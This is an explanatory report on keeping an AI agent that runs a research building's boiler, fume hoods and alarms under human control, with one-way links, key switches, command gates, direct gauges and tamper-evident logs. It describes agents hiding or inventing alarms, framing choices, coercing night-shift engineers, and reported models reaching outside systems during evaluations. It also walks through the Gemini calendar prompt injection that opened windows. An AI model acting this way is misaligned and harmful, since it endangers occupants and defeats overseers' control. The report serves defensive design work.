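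The FBI also reports that the intruders came back after August to read files about how the plant had responded. If the engineers wrote up an incident in the maintenance tickets, the building's agent could read about their response without breaking in. The engineers should keep those records on paper or on a computer the agent can't access.

### Levels and zones

Engineers often describe industrial networks with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment by how close it is to the physical process. The table uses the levels as CISA and ASD's ACSC define them.

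| Level | What it contains | Examples in the research building |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Pressure transmitter, gas valve, fans, locks |
| 1 | Local controllers | Boiler controller, fan controllers |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or area | Operators' screen for the boiler |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Building management system, stored readings |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Email, room bookings, maintenance tickets |

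Owners put checkpoints between the levels, especially between 3 and 4. An infected attachment on an office computer then has to get past several checkpoints before it can affect the gas valve. Owners have to pay for the equipment and the staff to maintain it, and each new connection takes longer to set up.

An agent that reads email and sends commands to the building management system undermines this arrangement. An attacker can plant an instruction in a supplier's manual, and the agent can pass it from level 4 to the boiler without anyone breaking into a system. The owner could use two agents instead. One would read the email and could only fill in a short form with a room, a time and a temperature. The other would receive the form, but not the email, and send the commands.

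The levels also don't separate control from protection, since the boiler's ordinary controller and a safety controller are both at level 1. Engineers therefore divide the network into zones, which are groups of devices with similar security needs, and restrict the connections between zones.

Dragos compares several ways to connect a safety zone. Sharing the control network saves wiring and lets operators see safety readings on their usual screens, but an intruder on that network can attack the safety controllers directly. A read-only firewall blocks this attack unless the intruder finds a flaw in the firewall. Engineers then have to walk to the safety workstation to make changes, which is tolerable because safety programs rarely change. A completely separate network has no firewall to break through, but the ordinary control system cannot use the safety sensors' readings.

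### One-way links and key switches

A one-way data link lets readings out of the safety zone without letting anything in. A common design is an optical fibre with a light source at the safety end and only a detector at the other. Since the detector can't emit light, no command can travel back, even if an agent controls every computer on the receiving side.

The link also blocks useful traffic. The receiver can't signal that a reading was lost, so the sender has to repeat everything. Remote support is impossible, and someone has to carry updates in by hand on a drive that could be infected. These drawbacks are acceptable for the research building's safety controllers, but the same link can't go in front of the boiler's ordinary controller, which has to receive setpoints.

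A key switch in its run position stops anyone from loading a new program onto the controller. The main drawback is the time it takes to use. According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, the walk from the Saudi plant's control room to the controllers takes ten minutes. An engineer who loads programs from the control room has to make two round trips, one to turn the key to "program" and one to turn it back, which take 40 minutes in total. At one change a month, that is eight hours a year. This isn't much, but the second trip is tempting to skip because the new program already works. The podcast's narrator guesses that this kind of laziness is why the keys at the plant were left in "program".

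Designers can make the second trip unnecessary by putting the workstation next to the controller. They can also choose a switch that releases its key only in the run position, so an engineer has to lock the program before taking the key away. In the research building, the alarm for program mode should be a lamp wired directly to the switch, because the agent helps decide which alarms the operators read.

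Some key switches physically disconnect the circuit that writes to the controller's memory. Others only signal the firmware to refuse changes, so a flaw in the firmware could let a change through even when the key is in the locked position. Owners should ask the manufacturer which kind they are buying.

### Checking requests from outside

Process plants have a similar problem with optimisation software, which is most useful if it can change settings but usually runs outside the core control system. NAMUR, a German association for automation in the process industry, has published two recommendations that address this. NE 175 gives outside applications read-only access, and NE 178 also lets them request changes (Pakala and Diedrich, 2025, *Modelling of the NAMUR NE 178 "Verification of Request" concept*).

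A related manuscript by the two researchers, *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, demonstrates the scheme with a water tank. An outside application asks the plant to close the valve that fills the tank. The request then goes through these steps:

1. An outer server confirms the application's identity and checks that it may make requests.
2. The same server checks the request against rules written by the plant's owner.
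3. An inner server translates the request into a change to a particular valve.
4. It checks that the plant is ready, including whether any staff who have to be there are present.
5. It checks that the change is needed and possible. If a request involves several devices, either all of them change or none do.

In the example, the valve may close only if the water is above the midpoint between its minimum and maximum levels. If those were 2 and 8 metres, the server would refuse a request to close the valve when the water was at 4 metres. The servers log every request and reply.

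This is similar to the research building's command gate, except that the application never communicates with the inner server. According to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*, the application learns only the status of its request and receives no details of the plant's internal systems. Withholding those details makes it harder for a hostile application to map the plant, but it would help less against the building's agent, which has the manuals.

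The scheme takes work to maintain, because someone has to write rules and a translation for every kind of request. Pakala and Diedrich's demonstration had only two kinds, opening the valve and closing it, and they didn't test it against an attacker.

The list of allowed requests should not include changes to a safety function. The owner also has to decide who may edit the rules. The same question arises with NAMUR's NE 194, an interface that checks commands from outside control programs against configurable limits, because someone has to decide who may change those limits.

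### Agents that find software flaws

Firewalls, passwords and NAMUR's two servers all depend on software, which may contain flaws that an agent can find. Evaluations from 2026 suggest that the best models are good at finding such flaws.

In May, Claude Mythos became the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* gives the success rate, second-hand, as about 3 in 10 attempts. In October, the consultancy Booz Allen reported that models had achieved every objective in eight scenarios in its isolated industrial laboratory, according to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026).

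The newest result is for an office network, which an intruder often has to cross before reaching physical equipment. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the results show what the models can do, not how the public versions behave. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

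Isolation can also fail because of a simple setup mistake. Anthropic reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cyber evaluations that should have had no internet connection.

An intruder who gets into a control network may still be unable to cause a particular harm there. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that attackers who reach industrial machinery differ in whether they understand it well enough to break it. In 2017, Dragos thought an intruder probably couldn't learn enough about a plant through its network alone to cause physical damage by altering the safety system. Disabling a safety system also does nothing by itself while the rest of the plant runs properly, as US government analysts quoted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security pointed out, so an intruder has to disrupt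 the process as well.

The building's agent already has both these advantages, since it knows the equipment and its job is to control the process. Keeping it away from the safety functions is therefore even more important than keeping out a stranger.

An owner should assume that a capable agent may eventually get past any barrier made only of software. A second firewall of the same make wouldn't help much, since it would have the same flaws. A one-way fibre, a key that disconnects the memory and a switch that needs a hand tool add more protection because an agent can't get past them just by finding a software flaw. The remaining weakness is that an agent might persuade the person who holds the key to use it, as a model persuaded a junior employee in the tests by Lynch and colleagues.

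An agent might also gain leverage by making operators doubt their protection. Dragos notes that any noticeable change to a safety system can halt a plant while engineers investigate. The agent could even falsely claim to have changed the fume-hood program, and the chemists would have to stop work until someone checked. The engineers should keep a trusted offline copy of each safety program and practise comparing it with the installed version. If the comparison takes ten minutes, the threat will disrupt work very little.

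### Agents that write controller code

An agent can also influence equipment by writing the programs that run it. Industrial plants mostly use programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that engineers reprogram when the equipment or the work changes. CISA and ASD's ACSC expect manufacturers to offer more devices with AI that can design and modify control logic. Where AI updates this logic, they recommend adding points where a person has to intervene, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold.

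Suppose the building's agent rewrites the boiler's start-up sequence to save gas. An engineer who understands the boiler should check the new program against a list of things it must never do, such as open the gas valve before the fan has cleared the furnace. As with a hazard analysis, people should write the list before they see the AI's work.

Testing can't cover every sequence of events, but formal verification sometimes can. A tool checks mathematically whether any combination of inputs could make the program break a stated rule. Few building owners employ someone who can do this. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) presents it as a service that one organisation can provide to another, with a safety-critical case study from the physics laboratories CERN and GSI. The proof covers only the stated rules, so it would not detect that a rule about low water was missing.

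The agent should not write the safety program as well, even if its code is excellent, because it could make the same mistake in both. Suppose the boiler had a programmable interlock in place of its mechanical switch, and a technician replaced its transmitters with ones that measure 0 to 25 bar. The agent still assumes the old range of 0 to 16 bar in both programs, so each calculates:

calculated pressure = real pressure × 16 ÷ 25

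The control program raises the pressure until it calculates 7 bar, at which point the real pressure is 10.9 bar. That is above the 10 bar limit, but the interlock also calculates 7 bar and does nothing. It would cut off the gas only at a real pressure of 15.6 bar. A different engineer, working from the label on the new transmitter, would probably have used the right range.

An agent trying to create a gap could also split it between the two programs, so that each looked harmless to a reviewer who read it alone. Using a second copy of the same model to write the safety program wouldn't solve this, because the copies may make the same errors or have the same aims. The teaching notes *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Niedermaier, 2026) recommend separate teams and no shared code for control and safety.

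Someone also has to confirm that the controller is running the program the reviewer approved. A tool can calculate a short fingerprint of the approved program. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. The engineer prints it and compares it with the fingerprint on the safety controller's own display. The building management system's display is less trustworthy because the agent might be able to change what it shows.

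### Access rules for the research building

The table gives one way to assign access. "None" in the last column means the agent has no account, connection or tool call that can make the change.

| What can change | Who changes it | What they need | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler's pressure limit | Boiler technician, with the facilities engineer present | Hand tool at the switch | Read the boiler's pressure |
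| Bypass of the boiler's switch | Boiler technician, after shutting off the gas by hand | Key from the manager | None |
| Fume-hood safety program | Outside safety engineer, with the facilities engineer present | Key switch, and a workstation in a locked cabinet | Read the air flow through a one-way link |
| Safety controllers' firmware | Manufacturer's technician, in the building | Key switch, and an update already tested on a spare controller | None |
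| Fire release for the doors | Fire alarm contractor | Key to the alarm panel | Read the alarm's status |
| Robot's speed and force limits | Robot technician | Cable at the robot | Read the limits |
| Command gate's rules and counters | Facilities engineer and manager together | Keyboard connected to the gate | Send requests for the gate to check |
| Fallback settings | Facilities engineer | Panel on each local controller | None |
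| Ordinary control programs | Facilities engineer, after someone else's review | Workstation on the control network | Draft changes |
| Spare parts for safety equipment | Technician, who tests the function afterwards | Approved parts list on paper | Report low stock |
| Change procedure | Manager | Signed paper copy | Suggest changes |

The table has no row for remote support because the manufacturer's staff would only give advice by telephone. A repair might then take a day longer while a technician travels to the building, and the chemists couldn't use the affected hoods in the meantime. Slower firmware updates are a more serious drawback, since known flaws remain unfixed until someone has tested the update. The one-way link and the key make those flaws harder to exploit until then.

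Requiring two people for the most important changes guards against mistakes and makes coercion less rewarding. Suppose the agent threatens to let the laboratories freeze unless the engineer on the night shift loosens the gate's limits. The engineer can't do that without the manager, so the threat gains the agent nothing that night. The two-person rule should never apply to stopping equipment. Anyone in the building can press the robot's red button, and the engineer needs no one's permission to turn the key that disconnects the agent.

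## What operators see and what they are asked to approve

The two-person rule and the disconnect key work only if the people who use them know what is happening. In the research building, the agent supplies much of that knowledge, because it summarises the alarms, explains the state of the equipment and recommends what to do. It can therefore steer the operators into moving an actuator instead of moving it itself.

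Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, points out that an agent's advice alone can change how operators interpret alarms, which repairs they do first and how they understand the plant's limits. Koelemij, who has worked in process automation for more than 45 years, sees the person who makes the final decision as the last barrier between bad advice and its consequences. But an engineer who can't check the advice will probably follow it, which means the agent is making the decisions in practice.

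### Hiding, inventing and framing

Suppose the boiler's water level is falling, and the agent's morning summary includes the low-water warning only as one of "12 routine boiler notices". The agent has hidden a dangerous condition, and the engineer is unlikely to ask about a warning they have never seen. An honest agent can cause the same problem by overlooking the warning. CISA and its partner agencies warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss critical safety information when the AI does.

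The agent can also report a condition that doesn't exist. If it falsely reports a gas leak at the boiler, the engineer may close the gas valve by hand, cutting off the building's heat. The command gate can't prevent this, because the agent never sent a command.

An agent can steer an operator's choice without saying anything false. Suppose a fan bearing is wearing out. The agent says the operator can either close four laboratories for a week of repairs or spare the fan by postponing the drill planned for next month, in which staff work without the agent. It doesn't mention that the storeroom has a spare bearing, which a technician could fit in two hours.

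An alarm that reaches people without passing through the agent protects against the agent hiding a problem, and a direct reading can expose a problem the agent made up. Neither helps against framing, where the agent reports a real problem, such as a worn bearing, but leaves out an option for dealing with it, so somebody has to think of that option themselves.

### What the operators at Natanz saw

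Stuxnet, malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-documented case of false readings hiding an attack on equipment. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, which spin fast and are very sensitive to gas pressure. An early version of Stuxnet, apparently active by late 2007, closed valves so that gas could flow into groups of centrifuges but not out.

Before closing the valves, the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. It then replayed them in a loop, as Langner explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). The control room screens showed the recording while the real pressure rose. The malware also blocked operators from changing the valves during the attack, according to the security company Symantec.

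The plant had alarm software, but it depended on the same controller as the screens. The malware had taken over that controller, so the alarm software and the screens received the same recorded values and were both wrong.

Separate pressure controllers were supposed to open exhaust valves if the pressure rose too high. Langner tentatively concludes that Stuxnet changed their calibration so that they treated any pressure as normal. The controllers' own displays would probably have been wrong too. A separate display is therefore not independent if the main controller can recalibrate it.

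Broken centrifuges didn't reveal the attack either, because they were common at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) reports that up to 20% crashed in the plant's early days. Stuxnet may have caused some of those failures, but poor operation could also explain them.

A later version, from 2009, raised the centrifuges' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them to 120 and brought them back up. It suspended the controller's normal program instead of replaying a recording, so the last normal speed stayed in the controller's memory. Any screen that took its reading from that memory would have kept showing that speed. Langner could not confirm that the control room had such a screen.

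The exact damage is uncertain, but the institute considers the later attack the more destructive of the two. It was also easier to notice. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard so many machines slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection in the centrifuge hall. The malware could not change the sound, so listening would have given them an independent check.

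Stuxnet could only display false numbers, but the building's agent could also explain away evidence that contradicted them. If an engineer noticed a strange noise, for example, the agent could say that a pump was due for service.

### Direct readings for the boiler

CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. Staff can do this easily with the boiler. A mechanical pressure gauge needs no electricity or software, because rising pressure slightly straightens a curved metal tube, which moves a needle. A sight glass, a strong glass tube connected to the boiler, shows the water level.

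These instruments are in the boiler room, but the engineer is usually elsewhere. The owner should therefore install a second pressure transmitter, on its own pipe, wired directly to a meter on the control room wall. A separate switch could ring a bell there at 8.5 bar, above the normal 7 but below the 10 bar at which the gas valve closes. Neither signal should pass through the building management system.

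The engineer can also check the displayed pressure by measuring a different physical quantity. The temperature of steam above boiling water depends on its pressure, and is about 170°C at 7 bar and 184°C at 10 bar. If a thermometer on the boiler reads 184°C while the screen displays 7 bar, something is wrong, and the engineer should shut off the gas before investigating.

The engineer should compare the agent's account with a direct reading at an unpredictable time in every shift. They should write down the gauge reading first, then ask the agent for the pressure without revealing the reading, since the agent could repeat it. If the gauge is accurate to 0.2 bar and the transmitter to 0.1 bar, a difference of more than 0.3 bar needs investigating.

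These comparisons are good at catching long deceptions. With three shifts a day, a reading that stays false for 24 hours will be checked three times. But if the agent falsifies the pressure for only 20 minutes of an eight-hour shift, a single check at a random time has a 4% chance of falling within those 20 minutes. The bell monitors the pressure continuously, so it protects against short deceptions.

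### A fire alarm the agent can't silence

The fire alarm panel should have its own detectors, battery and line to the fire service. The agent can read the panel's status but cannot silence the bells, delay a call or cancel one. The agent should also lose its permission to cancel calls from the laboratory gas detector, a power that many models misused in Anthropic's emergency-alert test.

Without the agent, there will be more false calls. If 12 false alarms a year each send 60 people outside for 20 minutes, those people lose a total of 240 working hours. When a single smoke detector goes off, the panel could ring the bells at once but wait three minutes before calling, if the fire service allows it. Someone who has checked the room could cancel the call with a key at the panel. If nobody canceled it in time, the call would go out automatically. A second detector or a manual alarm button would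 trigger the call immediately.

The agent can still send messages, so it could tell everyone that the bells are only a test. Staff need a rule that they may leave a room because of a warning from the agent, but must never stay because of its reassurance. Leaving unnecessarily usually wastes a few minutes, while staying during a real alarm could kill them. The agent could still exploit a false warning, for example to empty the control room, so the operators need a second disconnect switch outside the building.

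The table gives direct checks for some statements that the agent might make about the boiler and the fire alarm.

| The agent's statement | Direct check | If the two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The steam pressure is 7 bar | Needle gauge on its own pipe | Shut off the gas by hand |
| The water level is normal | Sight glass | Shut off the gas by hand |
| The burner is off | Inspection window and gas meter | Close the main gas valve |
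| The smoke alarm in laboratory 3.12 was a test | Fire alarm panel and the contractor's paper schedule | Evacuate the building |
| The fire service is on its way | Call from an ordinary telephone | Report the fire again |

### Logs the agent can't edit

After an incident, the operators need to know what happened and what the agent told them at the time. A separate recorder should store the readings from the second pressure transmitter, the fire alarm panel's events, every command that reaches the gate and every message from the agent. The agent can send entries to the recorder but can't change or delete them.

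Each log entry could include a fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, like the fingerprints engineers use to check safety programs. Changing an old entry would then alter every later fingerprint. If the engineer prints the latest fingerprint each evening, anyone can later check whether the log up to that evening has changed.

A fingerprint can't reveal that an entry was false from the start. The log therefore has to record the agent's statements separately from the sensor readings, so that an investigator can compare them.

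An owner who relies on people or another model to watch the agent's actions and written reasoning, instead of using these instruments, could lose protection with each new model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A pressure gauge works equally well however opaque the agent becomes.

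### How well people check an agent's requests

Human approval is a common safeguard for actions that automatic checks can't judge, and developers have added confirmation prompts even to home assistants. Software outside the agent has to enforce the approval, because the agent may ignore an instruction to ask for it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when told to stop.

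Yan also tested how well people use a working approval step. In the study, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action let through 96 of the 238 actions that exceeded the request, or 40%.

Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They received about 11 prompts each instead of 18, yet 60% of the excessive actions went ahead, nearly all with a participant's approval. In a third group, where a model reviewed the actions automatically, about 46% went ahead. The designs differed in several ways, but the results suggest that asking people less often doesn't guarantee they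 will check more carefully.

By comparison, a safety function has to work on at least 90% of demands to reach SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. The comparison is harsh, because some participants may have been happy with an action they hadn't requested, and no real money or safety was at risk. An engineer who knows the building might do much better. But the building's agent could learn which requests the engineer usually approves, whereas Yan's agent followed a script.

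Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people overlook problems that a system fails to flag and also act on its incorrect advice. An agent can exploit these errors by hiding a real condition or reporting a false one.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often people followed incorrect advice from an AI. Members of the public and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, identified aircraft in ten scenarios and could change their answers after seeing the AI's advice. The public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. The cadets' training may have helped, but it didn't appear to make them more willing to accept correct advice. These rates may be low partly because participants had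 to give their own answer first. The experiment didn't test whether people would notice a problem that the AI hid by leaving it out.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their real jobs. This is encouraging for a facilities engineer reviewing one unusual request, but less so for one reviewing the fiftieth request of a night shift.

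Repeated prompts can also cause approval fatigue, in which people get used to them and stop reading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both identify this as a core weakness. It also describes Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. It reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. Interrupting works well for heating but may come too late for the robot.

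### What an approver needs

The engineer who approves requests needs enough time to check each one. If a proper check takes four minutes, 60 requests would take up half of an eight-hour shift, while six would take 24 minutes. The command gate should decide routine requests by fixed rules and send the engineer only a few unusual ones. An unanswered request should expire and count as refused, so that the agent gains nothing by asking when the engineer is busy. Urgent protective actions shouldn't need approval at all.

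The approver also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Suppose the agent asks to unlock the loading bay from 2:00 to 2:30 a.m. for a delivery. The approval screen should show the exact command the gate received, with the agent's explanation on a separate page. The approver can then call the supplier at a number from their own list to check the delivery. Shah (2026), in *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, also recommends giving reviewers manageable workloads and the evidence behind an agent's warnings.

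An explanation from the agent cannot replace that evidence. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations can make people rely on AI even more. They reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, and it is the best available defence against framing. An engineer who has already written "check the storeroom for a spare bearing" is less likely to accept a choice between closing four laboratories and postponing the drill.

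A second approver may help less than the owner expects. If each person independently let through 40% of excessive requests, both would approve only 16%. But two people who read the same misleading summary are likely to make the same mistake, so the real figure could be higher. The second approver should get their information from a different source, for example by looking at the loading bay while the first calls the supplier.

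Approvers must have the authority to refuse without asking anyone else, and refusing should take no more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people working with an AI's suggestions were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A form that lets the engineer approve a request with one click but requires a written paragraph to refuse it favours the agent.

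Finally, refusing must not count against the approver, even if the request turns out to have been harmless. Suppose the agent sends the manager a monthly report on how much energy the engineer's refusals have wasted. Even if every figure were correct, the engineer would feel pressure to approve more. The manager should therefore not judge engineers by how many requests they approve, and should calculate the cost of refusals without using the agent's figures.

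## Failures in smart homes and automated buildings

Unlike the research building, most homes have no engineer on shift who can read a gauge and turn a key. Residents tend to buy what is easy to install, and the manufacturer decides which accounts, apps and servers can operate the locks and heating. People have lost control of their own equipment this way without a capable AI being involved.

### Apps that could do more than they asked

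Samsung's SmartThings connects home devices from many makers to one hub and one phone app. In 2015 its store offered 521 small programs that automated those devices. Fernandes, Jung and Prakash examined the source code of 499 of them in *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (2016).

SmartThings grouped permissions into "capabilities". The lock capability covered both locking and unlocking, so an app that only locked the door at night could also unlock it. More than 55% of the apps had unused rights of this kind.

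Installing an app could also give it access it hadn't requested. For example, if a resident installed an app that monitored batteries, the phone would list every device with a battery but not the capabilities the app had requested. If the resident chose the front-door lock, the app could do everything the lock could do, including opening the door and setting new entry codes. This design gave more than 42% of the apps capabilities they didn't use. These apps may overlap with the 55% that had excess access for another reason, so at least 55% of the apps had excess access, and the share could be almost all of them.

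Developers often couldn't avoid the problem, because SmartThings gave them no way to request less access. The researchers also found 68 apps that already used the extra access to offer additional features. Tightening the permissions would have broken those apps, which is one reason such a design is hard to fix once people depend on it.

The team demonstrated the risk with an app disguised as a battery monitor, which read door lock codes as the resident programmed them and sent them out by text message. In another demonstration, an app without permission to use the siren forged a smoke detector report, which caused a legitimate alarm app to sound the siren. If a resident had set the front door to unlock during a fire, the same forged report might have unlocked it.

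An earlier review of the SmartThings hub by the security company Veracode covered matters such as encryption and strong passwords. The only problem it found was an open debugging connection, which SmartThings later closed. Encryption keeps strangers from reading or changing a command on its way to the lock, but it doesn't stop an app from sending a command it should never have been able to send.

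Fernandes and colleagues suggest grouping commands by risk. Turning an oven on can start a fire, while turning it off is relatively safe, so an app that needs only the "off" command shouldn't receive the "on" command. But being able to turn the heating off in January gives somebody leverage, and apps would get that command freely under a rule written to prevent fires.

SmartThings said it had taken steps to address the flaws but played down the risk, SecurityWeek reported. The old app system has since disappeared. Samsung's *The New Era of Edge and Matter* (2022) announced that support for apps in the old programming language would end on 30 September 2022, and SmartThings gave 31 December as the shutdown date. The replacement moved the processing for devices connected to the hub from the company's servers to the hub itself. This makes the home faster and more reliable, but an app with too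 much access to a lock is just as dangerous when it runs on the hub. The 2016 percentages describe the old platform, so they can't show how much access today's apps have.

### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

The SmartThings apps followed instructions that a programmer had written, but a language model can also follow instructions that an attacker has put in the text it reads, which is called prompt injection. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated this on Google's Gemini assistant, which could read a user's calendar and control devices at home. They sent calendar invitations with instructions planted in the titles. When the user asked about upcoming events and then gave an ordinary reply, Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights in a real apartment.

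The researchers attacked only their own accounts. A real attacker would have needed the victim's email address and an invitation that the calendar accepted. Users can restrict invitations to known senders, but those may include a colleague or a former partner.

Google had tried to separate the calendar from the home's devices. One agent read the calendar, another controlled the devices, and only a central model could start either agent. But the central model also received whatever the calendar agent read out, including event titles, so the planted text reached a component with the authority to open windows. The research building's two-agent arrangement restricts input to a short form, but a home assistant that has to read out event titles can't do that. It needs a barrier between reading a title and operating a device.

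Nassi and colleagues rated the danger by combining an attack's impact with its likelihood, a method adapted from a car security standard. They then estimated how much a set of defences would reduce the risk.

| What the attack did | Impact | Risk without the defences | Estimated risk with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the windows | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Switched on the boiler | Moderate | High | Low |
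| Switched the lights | Moderate | High | Low |

The windows scored highest because somebody outside could photograph the resident, and a burglar could climb in. The boiler's rating depends more on how easy the attack was than on the harm it did. Heating a 150-litre tank from 15°C to 60°C uses about 8 kilowatt-hours, which costs little if the thermostat then stops the heater. The paper rates 73% of the threats it covers as high to critical, although only 10 of the 14 individual ratings it lists, or 71%, fall in that range.

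The lower ratings depend on a forecast of how hard the attack would become. The researchers gave six factors a score from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks, and took the average. With the defences in place, they scored equipment and expertise at 1 each, opportunity at 3, knowledge of the target and preparation time at 0 each, and the victim's involvement at 2:

likelihood = (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6 ≈ 1.17

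An average from 0.6 up to 1.2 counts as "unlikely". Preparation scores 0 on the assumption that an attacker would need months. If an attacker could prepare in under a month, that score would rise to 1 and the average to 1.33, which counts as "moderately likely". The windows would then be a high risk again and the boiler a medium one.

### Google's fixes and the next attack

The team told Google about the attacks in February 2025. Google called them theoretical, although the researchers had filmed them working. The company still sped up several defences and tested them by rerunning the original attacks with many variations. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists five layers of defence. Google uses separate models to look for malicious instructions in emails and files, adds reminders for Gemini to stick to the user's task, and filters out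 suspicious links. Gemini also asks the user to confirm risky actions and notifies them when it has stopped an attack. According to Google's statement in the paper, the confirmations also cover potentially risky control of devices.

Researchers at SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, soon found another way to control home devices, using notifications from messaging apps such as WhatsApp, according to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*. They reported the problem in August 2025, and Google fixed it in mid-November by improving the models that look for malicious text. The forecast of "unlikely" seems optimistic, since this attack got around the new defences within months.

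Google doesn't expect to solve indirect prompt injection permanently (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). It now keeps its fixed rules, such as when to ask the user and which tools may follow one another, in a central policy engine, where staff can change a rule faster than they can retrain a model.

Another advantage of a fixed rule for equipment is that it doesn't have to recognise the attack. An assistant could refuse to operate any device in a conversation where it has read text from an outside source, unless the resident approves the exact command. The rule would apply even if the attack used new wording or arrived through a new messaging app. It would annoy a resident who asks about the day's meetings and then wants the heating on, and frequent prompts could lead residents to approve commands without checking them.

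Nassi and colleagues propose a subtler version, in which the assistant works out what to do twice, with and without the outside text, and asks the user only if the results differ. If the user had said nothing about windows and only the run with the invitation opened them, the invitation must have caused it. The researchers also recommend a countdown before the device moves and a button to reverse the action, but both work only if the resident is paying attention. A window restrictor, a short metal arm that limits the opening to about 10 centimetres, would keep most burglars out even if the resident was asleep.

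### Locked out of an office building

Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) describes an attack in October 2021 in which intruders disabled three quarters of the several hundred automation devices in a German office building. The light switches, motion detectors and shutter controllers lost their programming, and a password that only the attackers knew prevented anyone from reloading it. Unlike the people in the Gemini demonstration, who could close the window again, the building's owners had no easy remedy.

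The building used KNX, a communication standard common in Europe. An ordinary light switch opens and closes the lamp's circuit, whereas a KNX switch sends a message along a thin cable to a separate device, the actuator, which switches the lamp on. Each of these devices has its own small memory and program, and no central computer runs them. This design limits breakdowns because one failed part doesn't stop the rest, but it also meant that the owners had no single machine from which to restore the building.

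KNX devices can hold a password, the BCU key, that blocks changes to their programs. Many installers never set one, so an attacker who reaches the device first can set the key and lock the owner out. CISA's *KNX Protocol* (2023) warns that devices without a key are open to this attack, and that users who lose access may have no way to reset them.

Guessing the key was impractical. It is four bytes long, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations, and trying them all at ten guesses a second would take almost 14 years. According to *House of Br1cks*, a presentation by Eberstaller, one of the investigators, the manufacturers considered the devices beyond repair and recommended replacing them at a cost of more than $100,000.

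In the meantime, staff turned the lights on and off at the circuit breakers. HSToday reports that they relied on manual controls for weeks. The breakers worked because they interrupt the current directly, without needing to receive messages. They give only crude control, though, since each one switches a whole circuit and can't set which way a shutter moves.

Eberstaller's team at Limes Security eventually found the attackers' key in the memory of one of the disabled devices. The engineering firm could then unlock the devices and reload the building's programming, because it still had a copy. Dark Reading also reports that another European engineering firm had since suffered a very similar attack.

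The attackers never asked for money, so they did damage without coercing anyone. But an owner facing a $100,000 replacement bill and weeks of disruption could have been tempted to pay half that for the key. The owner would have had no need to buy it if they had set the key themselves and kept it in a safe with a copy of the programming. Preparing for recovery therefore reduces an attacker's leverage even when it doesn't prevent the attack.

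ABB's *Setting or activating the BCU key by a "Cyber Attack"* (2022) advises owners never to make a KNX system directly reachable from the internet, and to require a VPN, an encrypted connection, for any outside access. These measures keep strangers out, but they don't restrict a building's agent that already has access to the system. An agent that only sends commands to lamps and shutters doesn't need the software that programs the devices. If it had that software and nobody had set the BCU key, it could set the key and lock out the owners, as the intruders did.

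### When the manufacturer's server fails

A home can also stop responding without an attacker. Android Central's *Google Home outage left Nest devices stuck and unresponsive* describes a widespread outage in August 2026 in which displays froze on white or loading screens, voice commands failed, and scheduled routines didn't run. One editor asked a device to turn off a television, got an error, and waited about 30 seconds on the second attempt.

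Owners restarted their devices and routers, and some restored the factory settings, but in many cases this made no difference. The hardware was probably fine. Google's servers handle the voice commands, routines and device controls, and owners cannot restart those servers. A factory reset can leave the owner worse off if the device needs the same servers to set itself up again.

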